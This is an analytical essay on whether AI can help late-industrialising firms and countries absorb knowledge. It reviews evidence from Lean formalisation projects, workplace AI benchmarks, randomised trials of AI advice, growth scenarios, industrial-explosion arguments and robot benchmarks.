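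An AI model covers a wider range of subjects than any single employee. In the firms that Cohen and Levinthal studied, the chemist and the metallurgist were different people, so each firm needed gatekeepers and a shared language to connect them. One model covers both subjects, so no knowledge is lost in communication between specialists. But a thousand copies of that model have only the same knowledge as one copy, so they lack the variety that Cohen and Levinthal wanted in a group. Mixing models from different developers might help a little, though the developers probably train them on much the same texts.

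A very high score for written knowledge is less of an advantage in the steel industry than it sounds. The contents of the textbooks are certainly related to a new steelworks, but China's machines-only steel plants had engineers and were supposed to get blueprints, and they still lost their lead.

### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

The most impressive evidence on assimilation comes from mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They produced 43.1 million lines of code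 in 24 days, working through about 625 pages a day.

Copying without understanding would not have worked, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. The project also exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom singled out 34 more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one.

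One part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years to put into checkable form. That figure comes from *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily on a similar project at Tsinghua University. In 2026 the Tsinghua system, FormaTheoria, took just over six months to formalise that theorem and three that build on it, working from 1,037 pages of books and articles. When Han's report appeared in early September, Zhou Yuan, one of the project's researchers, thought the complete classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

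People still did much of the work. Cureton and colleagues name 31 human contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and they gave the agents a blueprint of the proof to start from. The 24 days may not include the time spent preparing it.

By Cohen and Levinthal's criteria, this field should have been very hard to learn, because its results are complex and build on one another. The agents learned it quickly, probably because nearly everything they needed was in writing or could be worked out from it, and because Lean checked whether each step was right. An engineer reading a blast furnace manual has no such check and has to melt some iron to find out whether an instruction works in a particular furnace. The rate of 625 pages a day is therefore a fair guide to how fast an AI could get through a steelmaker's library, but a poor one to how fast it could learn to make steel.

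### Picking out what matters

Axiom's agents knew what to prove, but research staff often have to decide for themselves what is worth finding out. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work of this kind. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) then graded six leading models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

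Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI could do 65 per cent of the job. The 35 per cent that the models missed may also be the hardest part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

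A second round three weeks later tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. This kind of judgement evidently doesn't follow automatically from general ability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

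The theory doesn't easily explain that preference. Cohen and Levinthal blamed such mistakes on too little knowledge, but these models know a great deal, so recognising value must take something besides knowledge of the subject, perhaps experience of seeing which past findings turned out to matter. Another explanation is that Epoch wrote the standard, so part of the score measures how well a model fits its preferences. A new human employee would probably miss some of those in the first week too.

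A latecomer can see which products and methods have already succeeded, but when its batches spoil, it still has to work out which of the many differences between its plant and the leader's is the cause.

### From knowing to doing

Models apply knowledge best when the task is clearly defined. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In the November round, two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

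A working day contains many such tasks, and the instructions change as it goes on. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 per cent, and 13 other models each completed fewer than 20 per cent. If each day's result were independent of the others, the best model would complete all five days of a working week about 16 per cent of the time.

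All 18 models were presumably trained on much the same material, so differences in book knowledge are unlikely to explain why some finished more than half of their days and most finished hardly any.

These scores may become outdated. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best entry gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of the same model family, while OpenAI's best entry gained none.

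### How hard it tries

For an AI, effort depends largely on money and chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips. At that rate, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months, faster than any human workforce grows. AI can also work for long periods, as in a single run of FormaTheoria that lasted more than nine days.

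Yet the models in Epoch's research tasks often settled for their first attempt. They could easily have tried again, but they got no signal that they needed to. A Lean agent whose proof fails gets an error message and has to continue. The crises that Hyundai's managers constructed had a similar effect, because everybody could see whether the Pony had climbed the hill. An AI's persistence therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether it gets an outside signal that its work is unfinished.

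A plant does supply this kind of signal, since a cracked casting is clear evidence that something went wrong. But the signal often arrives late, and several different mistakes may cause the same crack.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The capability school would object that an AI's reading leaves out tacit knowledge, which is the most important part. Current models do better on tacit knowledge than this objection implies, but only under some conditions.

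Mathematical articles also contain gaps. Mathematicians write for specialists, so they leave out conditions they stated earlier or expect readers to see that two definitions are equivalent. According to Han, FormaTheoria had to make all of this explicit and referred doubtful points to people. An AI can therefore recover some unwritten knowledge, at least where the surrounding text limits what the missing piece could be.

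An AI can also learn unwritten rules by experiment. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, gives its score as 99.9 per cent. MindStudio, a software company, notes that an adapter preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison worked under less favourable conditions. The ARC Prize team behind the test called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning, but not proof of general intelligence. The score is still strong evidence that a current model can master something that no manual describes, if it can try things freely and see the results.

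Two failures in Epoch's tests are closer to what happens in a workplace. In one, Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. The model crammed too much information into its chart, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The designer had learned what to leave out, but the model did not learn this from the examples.

The other was a failure of troubleshooting. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Somebody who had run many such experiments would probably have suspected the set-up first. A plant operator also needs to suspect the equipment, because a strange reading may come from the ore or from a broken sensor, and the two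 require different responses.

These are single cases, and the next version of each model might have avoided them. A more convincing test would give an AI and experienced operators the same readings from real plants that had developed faults, some of them in the instruments, and let each ask for a limited number of further measurements. Comparing how many measurements each needed to find the fault would test unwritten knowledge much more directly than an examination.

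### Remembering one organisation

Like a new employee, an AI has to learn how a particular firm works, and it scores lowest on this. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, do not change in ordinary use. An agent that spends a month working in a company's files will start the next month without what it learned there unless someone has kept a record for it to read.

People who use agents for long projects have responded by writing down a great deal, including plans, status files, and notes on what each folder contains. FormaTheoria recorded its failed approaches as well as its successful ones so that it would not repeat the failures. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, with definitions and theorems that researchers and other AI agents can import into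 new proofs.

The library has an advantage over human memory because every agent, including those of rivals, can use it from the day it appears, whereas an engineer who leaves a firm takes years of experience along. This should help latecomers. However, the method only works for knowledge that a person or an agent can put into words or code, and a note that only refers the reader to a foreman for advice about a furnace is of limited use to an agent that can't find the foreman.

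Business users seem to notice the gap. CPA Practice Advisor's *When AI Falls Short, Only 8% Blame the Technology, Latch Research Finds* (2026) reports a survey in which 57 per cent of respondents blamed AI's failures on missing context, such as bad data or a system that did not understand how the work is done. Only 8 per cent blamed the technology. These are opinions about causes, and the two answers overlap, because a system that cannot learn how a company works arguably has a technical shortcoming.

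ORGWorld doesn't settle the matter, since following an organisation's rules for a day is different from learning them over months. A human recruit would make far fewer mistakes after three months in a job than at the start. A more informative test would keep an agent in the same job for that long, with and without its notes, and compare its mistakes in the first and last weeks.

### Pedota's revision

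All these scores rest on the assumption that a theory about people also applies to a machine. Pedota questions this assumption in *Minds and machines* (Research Policy, 2026). Cohen and Levinthal based absorptive capacity on the psychology of human memory. Pedota argues that AI instead gets knowledge by finding statistical patterns in very large quantities of data.

People develop expertise close to what they already know, and those who try to cover too many fields eventually become overloaded. An AI benefits from more data and more varied data, and Pedota holds that it can learn from data without earlier knowledge of the same field. He gives the example of an engineer looking for a new surface treatment, who could borrow from medical coatings or aerospace materials but would have to think of looking there. An AI trained on laboratory reports, failure logs and publications from several fields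 might suggest the connection unprompted.

Pedota therefore adds four things to the theory. The first is a firm's data heritage, all the data it has accumulated in any field, which becomes part of its knowledge base. Firms build this heritage through the second, data absorption effort, which is the resources they devote to acquiring and managing data. He separates this from the ordinary search for knowledge. Third, he argues that a model can store tacit knowledge as embeddings, long lists of numbers that capture patterns in what skilled people do, and so make it available to colleagues who never met those people. The fourth is cognitive duality, the ability to combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of the business. It requires AI specialists and experts in the field to work closely together, partly because conditions change and somebody has to notice when a model no longer fits.

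Pedota mapped earlier research on AI and knowledge in firms, then held 40 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with managers and technical staff at eight Italian companies. He chose companies that treat AI as a core asset, in fields such as health care, finance and creative content, and sorted the transcripts into themes.

This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it can't show whether the theory is true. All eight firms both sold and used AI. Pedota thinks this gave the interviewees a richer and more reliable view, but it also gave them a reason to think well of the product. He had no comparison group of firms without AI, and he did not measure how fast anyone learned. Every firm had fewer than 250 employees. The journal received the first version of the article in July 2024, so some of the interviews probably describe older systems, trained on a company's own records for tasks like credit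 scoring, rather than agents trained on most of the internet.

A model may learn to reproduce decisions that a skilled operator bases on tacit knowledge, but only if the company recorded both the decisions and what the operator was responding to. For example, if the operator was listening to the machine and nobody recorded the sound, the model cannot learn the skill from the data.

### Does prior knowledge still set the pace?

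Even if Pedota is right about how AI learns, prior knowledge may still determine how fast it learns, though a different kind of prior knowledge would matter. He accepts that data accumulate much as knowledge does, with each addition making the next more useful. His distinction between data and knowledge is also less clear for language models, because they learn mostly from text in which people wrote down what they knew.

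Suppose a human team setting up a new plant needs 300 days to study and design a process, then 50 trial runs of 12 days each, for a total of 900 days. An AI that finished the study and design in one day but needed the same trials would take 601 days. If its knowledge also halved the number of trials, it would take 301. Faster study saves about a third of the time, and trials take up nearly all the rest. The evidence from mathematics and puzzle games mostly concerns reading, or trials that take almost no time or money. It doesn't show how many trials an AI's general knowledge would save when each one is slow or expensive.

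Cohen and Levinthal would expect the saving to be large when the AI knows something closely related to the new process. Pedota's account suggests that data from distant fields could help too. One of his interviewees described this kind of work, which involves choosing the few samples a company should test next so that each new data point adds as much information as possible.

However, if data heritage governs learning, a steelmaker with 20 years of furnace readings will learn faster than a latecomer with none, and its lead will grow as it collects more. This resembles Cohen and Levinthal's lockout, except that the latecomer can see what it is missing. It could overcome this disadvantage by buying another plant's records, if any owner will sell them and they apply to different equipment. To test whether the records apply, a researcher could give the same model to several new plants, supply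 some of them with an older plant's records, and count the trials each needs to reach its promised output.

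## Does AI advice make up for missing expertise?

An AI can also advise the people who set up and run a new plant, instead of doing the work itself. Gerschenkron's argument suggests that the people who know least should gain most from the advice, because they have the most to borrow. Cohen and Levinthal's suggests the opposite, because people need some knowledge of a subject to recognise good advice about it and act on it.

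Suppose a novice scores 40 out of 100 at some job, an expert scores 80, and an AI working alone scores 70. If advice replaces expertise, a novice who follows it gains 30 points and the expert gains nothing. If advice instead makes each person's knowledge 20 per cent more productive, the novice gains 8 points and the expert gains 16. Experiments have found both patterns.

### Support agents and apprentices

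*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave some of them an assistant that used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could ignore.

The agents who got the assistant were better to begin with. They resolved 2.0 chats an hour before they had it and 2.5 afterwards, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent with his or her own earlier record:

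$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of chats that agent $i$ resolved per hour in month $t$, and $AI_{it}$ is 1 if the agent had the assistant and 0 if not. The other terms account for busy months ($\delta_t$), lasting differences between agents ($\alpha_i$), time in the job ($X_{it}$) and chance ($\epsilon_{it}$). The assistant's effect, $\beta$, was a 15 per cent increase. That is less than the 25 per cent rise in the raw figures, probably partly because agents improve with practice anyway. Managers decided who got the assistant when, so the estimate depends on the assumption that early and late users would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

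The less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, resolving about 30 per cent more chats an hour. Agents with two months' experience and the AI assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

This pattern fits how the assistant was trained. Its developers used past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant could therefore pass on habits that good agents might struggle to write down, such as asking more questions before diagnosing a problem. This case supports Pedota's claim that AI can store tacit knowledge, but most work leaves a less complete record than a support chat does. A latecomer also has no top performers of its own to learn from, so it would have to get such a tool from a supplier or a rival.

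*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar result from a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customer ratings rose most for the customer-service agents who had the lowest ratings beforehand.

AI can also help people with work they never trained for. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised the apprentices' productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on the tasks that apprentices without AI did worst, which suggests that AI advice replaced missing knowledge. But apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more, so prior knowledge still mattered, though it was knowledge of AI rather than of the task.

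AI advice did not fully replace expertise, even among highly educated workers. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a trial with 573 participants. They gave some consultants ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data science tasks outside their skills. On three tasks, those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it but lower than expert data scientists.

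### Small businesses in Kenya

Running a business is a much less well-defined job than answering a support question. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 640 Kenyan business owners that ran from May to November 2023. In the trial, 322 owners received an adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could ask anything about their business over WhatsApp. The rest received an online training guide.

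On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But it lowered results by nearly 10 per cent for owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, while those above the median may have gained more than 15 per cent. The evidence for the loss is stronger. According to the study's appendix, if the adviser had no effect, a loss like the weak performers' would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, and a gain like the strong performers' about 7 per cent of the time.

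The two groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different parts of the advice. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Otis and colleagues explain that the weak performers were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. These often raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough new business. The strong performers chose changes that suited their own businesses. One internet café owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

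Otis and colleagues conclude that the strong performers had better judgement. This is plausible and fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory, in which recognising the value of knowledge comes first. However, past profits are not the same as judgement. An owner who is short of cash may cut prices because that requires no money upfront, unlike buying gaming accessories. The trial also followed the businesses for only about three months after the owners got the adviser, and some advertising may take longer to pay off.

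### Novices doing hands-on work

AI advice may help less when the work is physical. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on practical tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, alone and without a teacher. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial.

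Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few completions, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. The biggest difference on a single task was in favour of AI, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, and fell just short of statistical significance. Nearly all the participants were beginners, so the trial can't show whether experienced laboratory workers would have gained more from the same advice.

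A much smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch beach balls. The team with Anthropic's model Claude completed more tasks and took about half as long. The model could not have done the job alone. In their report on a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy write that Claude Opus 4.1, the version the team used, got stuck on connecting to the robot, much as the team without AI did.

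With only two teams, one unusually good member could account for the result. It is also unclear how far these people were novices, since researchers at an AI company presumably know a good deal about software, which is closely related to programming a robot. Most of the laboratory participants had little relevant knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal would expect this difference between the two experiments, though the tasks also differed in how much they depended on manual skill.

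### Why the results differ

The support agents got specific advice from an assistant that had access to the whole conversation and was trained on the same job at the same company. It made no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation. The Kenyan adviser had only what the owner typed, so it could suggest several ideas without any information about which ones the shop could afford.

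The Kenyan owners therefore had to choose, and a simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a good suggestion raises profits by $g$, a bad one lowers them by $l$, and an owner picks a good one a fraction $p$ of the time. The average effect of each suggestion the owner follows is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $l/(g+l)$. If $g$ and $l$ are both 10 per cent, an owner who chooses well three times in four gains 5 per cent on average, and one who chooses well one time in four loses 5 per cent. Both could have received exactly the same list. If nine suggestions in ten were good, however, an owner who picked at random would gain 8 per cent.

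Support agents could ignore their assistant, but they seldom needed to, and those who followed it more closely gained more. A person's judgement should matter less as an adviser's suggestions improve. The support agents had GPT-3, the Kenyan owners had GPT-4 and the laboratory participants had models from mid-2025, all much weaker than today's Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The losses in Kenya might well be smaller with a current model. But cutting prices is good advice for some shops and bad advice for others, and even a very capable model needs information about the shop to distinguish them. It could prompt the owner for the accounts, though the owner may not keep any.

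Choosing well also includes knowing when to ask for help. *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (INFORMS, 2026), a press release about a study in *Management Science*, reports that the biggest gains came when workers understood their own strengths and limits, which helped them know when to rely on AI.

Quick feedback probably helps too. A support session lasts about 40 minutes, and by the end the agent usually has a good idea whether the suggested fix worked. Agents followed the assistant more over time, especially those who were sceptical at first. A shop owner who cuts prices may see more customers the same day but not know for weeks whether profits have risen. This is only a likely explanation, because the support desk and the Kenyan shops differed in all three respects at once and neither study varied feedback speed separately.

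An operator dealing with a faulty machine in a new plant is more like the support agent, provided the AI has access to the machine's readings and has learned from similar machines. A manager choosing a site or a supplier is more like the Kenyan shop owner, because there are many options, the right one depends on local conditions, and a mistake may take years to show. If these comparisons hold, AI advice would help inexperienced staff most with routine production and least with the investment tasks in Lall's matrix.

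### What people learn from the advice

A latecomer that relies on an adviser may not learn to manage without one, but the support agents did. When the software failed and made no suggestions, they were still more productive than before they first used it. The improvement was larger among agents who had used it longer, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely.

Other trials found little learning or even some harm. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that their consultants were better at answering technical questions once they no longer had ChatGPT. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse than those who had never had it, and gave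 up more often. Some of them may just have been annoyed at losing the tool, and ten minutes is too short to show the effects of months of use.

How people use the AI also seems to matter. In a randomised trial of 52 software developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI help lowered comprehension scores, except when developers used it for explanations rather than handing over the work. But Brosch and colleagues found no loss of immediate understanding among their apprentices.

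If the AI does the difficult part of the work, a firm may get the product without the absorptive capacity that usually comes from making it. The missing capacity need not slow the first years of production, and it may never matter if the AI remains available and keeps improving. But a firm that lost access to the AI would struggle, whereas Chinese steel plants that had received Soviet training kept improving after their instructors left.

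### Two scenarios for poorer countries

Imam and Temple ask the same question about whole countries. AI could mainly raise the productivity of skilled workers and well-run firms, and rich countries would then gain most because they have more of both. Or it could make it easier to learn about methods from elsewhere, check that they work and adapt them, which would most help countries where those abilities are scarce. For instance, AI can translate technical writing, which Japan's government once had to pay for.

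Two scenarios illustrate the difference by changing countries' chances of moving between four productivity groups. In one, AI improves those chances for countries in general, and in the other it mainly benefits countries that are already capable.

| Scenario | Average wait to leave the lowest group (years) | Average time from lowest to highest group (years) | Countries in lowest group after 100 years |
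|---|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues | 44.0 | 242 | 48% |
| AI helps countries broadly | 28.6 | 188 | 34% |
| AI mainly helps capable countries | 58.8 | 286 | 54.5% |

AI makes nobody less productive in absolute terms, but the third row is still worse than the first because a country that gains less than the leader falls further behind.

These results come from quite small changes. The share of countries leaving the lowest group every five years rises from 11.4 per cent to about 17.5 per cent in the hopeful scenario, and falls to about 8.5 per cent in the other. Imam and Temple chose the size of the changes themselves, and they present the scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. Catch-up is still far from rapid in the hopeful scenario, which shortens the wait about as much as if every country matched the past record of those with more human capital.

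They also tested a case in which AI only makes skilled workers more valuable. When they raised the assumed productivity premium for skilled labour from 1.8 to 3, countries with less education lost about 9 per cent relative to better-educated ones if their schooling did not improve, and about 5 per cent if it kept improving. These losses are modest next to existing productivity gaps, so if AI does greatly widen the gap between countries, the main cause is more likely to be differences in how well firms use it.

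The experiments include an example of each scenario from a fairly poor country. Most of the support agents worked in the Philippines, where the assistant helped the least experienced catch up with their colleagues. But an American company supplied the product, the customers and the records of good work, so the agents did not have to build a business around the advice. The Kenyan owners had to do that themselves, and the weaker ones fell further behind.

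Two other papers from the International Monetary Fund lean towards the less hopeful scenario. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They think better preparation and access would reduce the difference but probably not remove it. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that poorer economies adopt AI later than well-prepared ones and at first face higher costs of capital. They expect the resulting divergence to be temporary, though possibly long-lasting. Both papers' results are projections from economic models, not measurements of how much each country uses AI.

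Figures on AI use would answer only part of the question. In the Kenyan trial, 36 per cent of the owners were already using ChatGPT at least once a week, according to surveys taken within a year of its release in November 2022. The owners were not typical Kenyans, since their average age was 26 and about half had finished college, but for them the adoption lag was very short. Yet Otis and colleagues found no clear difference between frequent ChatGPT users and other owners in how much the adviser helped. A poor country could therefore have many AI users under either scenario, and the two would differ in whether its weaker firms became more productive.

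## How an AI scores on factories, suppliers and institutions

The capability school thought firms learned mainly by running plants, and Gerschenkron thought a latecomer needed natural resources, capital and an institution strong enough to bring them together. An AI has none of these itself, and even good advice about running a steelworks is of little use to someone who doesn't have one, so an AI's score depends largely on whose factories and money it works with.

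Suppose a German steelmaker uses an AI to plan and run a new steelworks, and the government of a country with iron ore, a port and hardly any industry uses the same AI for the same purpose. The AI starts with the same knowledge in both places. In Germany it can question the firm's foremen, order parts from a supplier an hour away and find a contractor who has installed the same type of furnace before. The other country has to import the furnace and spare parts, and probably has to bring in a contractor from abroad.

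The table gives rough judgements for the two cases.

| Condition | Advanced industrial economy | Country with little industry |
|---|---|---|
| Production experience | Fair: the AI can draw on the firm's staff and records | Very low |
| Suppliers and repair shops | High | Low |
| Equipment | Fair: on sale, often after a long wait | Low: mostly imported |
| Hands to do the work | High for people, low but rising for robots | Fair for people, very low for robots |
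| Capital | High if investors expect a profit | Low |
| An institution able to direct the project | Fair | Low, with exceptions |

An AI can write to a hundred suppliers in a morning, which helps with what Lall called linkage, but only if those suppliers exist. Suppose a plant needs ten outside inputs and delays are independent. If each input has a 99 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is about 90 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the figure drops to about 35 per cent. The AI could plan around late deliveries by holding larger stocks, but stocks tie up capital, which is also scarce in the second country.

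### The case for an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think AI could make physical industry grow extremely fast. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, growth begins with human workers. Even without better robots, AI would monitor manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them in real time, reorganise factories and coordinate large projects.

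Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so AI direction might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better organisation might triple output. Office workers whose jobs AI has taken over could move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers. The product is 12, which they round to about tenfold. They give no date for the change but think it could in principle come quite quickly, depending on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

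The capability school would doubt the factor of three most. Leading firms are ahead partly because they have better workers and machines, so the multiplication may count some advantages twice. If instructions were enough to close the gap between firms, consultants would have closed much of it already. The Brazilian steelworks, a success story, took seven years to slightly more than double its output without extra workers. At that pace, the sixfold rise in productivity that the first two factors imply would take about 18 years. An AI that measures every machine all day might raise productivity much faster than the Brazilian engineers did, but the experiments on AI advice produced nothing close to a sixfold gain.

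In the second stage, robots take over the manual work and factories build the machines for more factories. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast the robots and factories could multiply. The first compares manufacturing output with the capital that produces it. In 2022, the value added by American manufacturing was slightly under half the value of its physical capital. If all of it were invested in new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and good AI management might shorten this to a year or less. The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as a worker on $40,000 a year does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in robot-making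 lowers it to about one year.

One passage in the appendix instead gives "a few years" for the first doublings, and the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The first method also covers only manufacturing, although new factories need more mines and power stations, which use a lot of capital per dollar of output.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as experience makes robots cheaper. They think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Such estimates come mostly from industries that kept improving, but many infant industries in developing countries did not.

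### What robots can do now

Supporters of the industrial explosion idea have sorted the tasks that a self-expanding industrial economy would need. More than half, such as planning and paperwork, are unnecessary or need no body. Smaller shares involve operating vehicles or reading instruments, and about a third require movement and manual dexterity. If AI did everything else for free and the people it replaced all moved to the manual tasks, the same workforce could support roughly three times the output. Raising output much further would require robots with manual dexterity.

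Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, has done one such task in a working factory. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes trials on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

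The trial was a proof of concept. According to iFeng's *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. If a robot handled one bracket a minute and failed with 4 per cent of them, someone would have to fix about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. If a car needed ten brackets, only about two thirds of the sets would be complete. The robots also worked in a mature plant where people had already chosen the parts, laid out the line and arranged the deliveries, so the trial provides little evidence about starting a new one.

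In laboratory tests of the same model, reliability varied widely between tasks. Zhidx's *Google Unveils Its Strongest Robot VLA!* (2026) gives success rates of 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model succeeded 29 per cent of the time with the mug and never completed the other two tasks.

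General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra always succeeded at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, a task fairly close to factory work. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of only five dishes in the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

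Simulated robots do not wear out, and a benchmark of household and light industrial tasks leaves out heavy repairs and hot metal. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of an earlier Astra model on eight real robot set-ups as well as in simulation. The model did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks. On a real humanoid it spent about 90 per cent of each run deliberating, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour. In simulation the model could often succeed by trying again after a failure, but repeated attempts on real machines overheated motors and triggered safety stops.

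The team also ran the model in a simulated flat where time kept passing while it thought. It correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg that had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after that and the egg charred. A factory furnace would also keep heating while a model thought. Engineers can partly solve this problem by having a fast, specialised controller move the robot while the language model supervises. Ilie and colleagues found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), such a combination achieved a 48 per cent success rate on a set of gripper tasks.

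All these scores are rising quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-evaluation company Playground, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Playground calculates that if that pace continued, the top system a year from now could complete about 90 per cent of the hardest tasks in a major test on real robots, with each task taking minutes and costing roughly $12. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, but today's failure rates are probably a poor basis for predicting slow progress.

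### Touch, strength and practice

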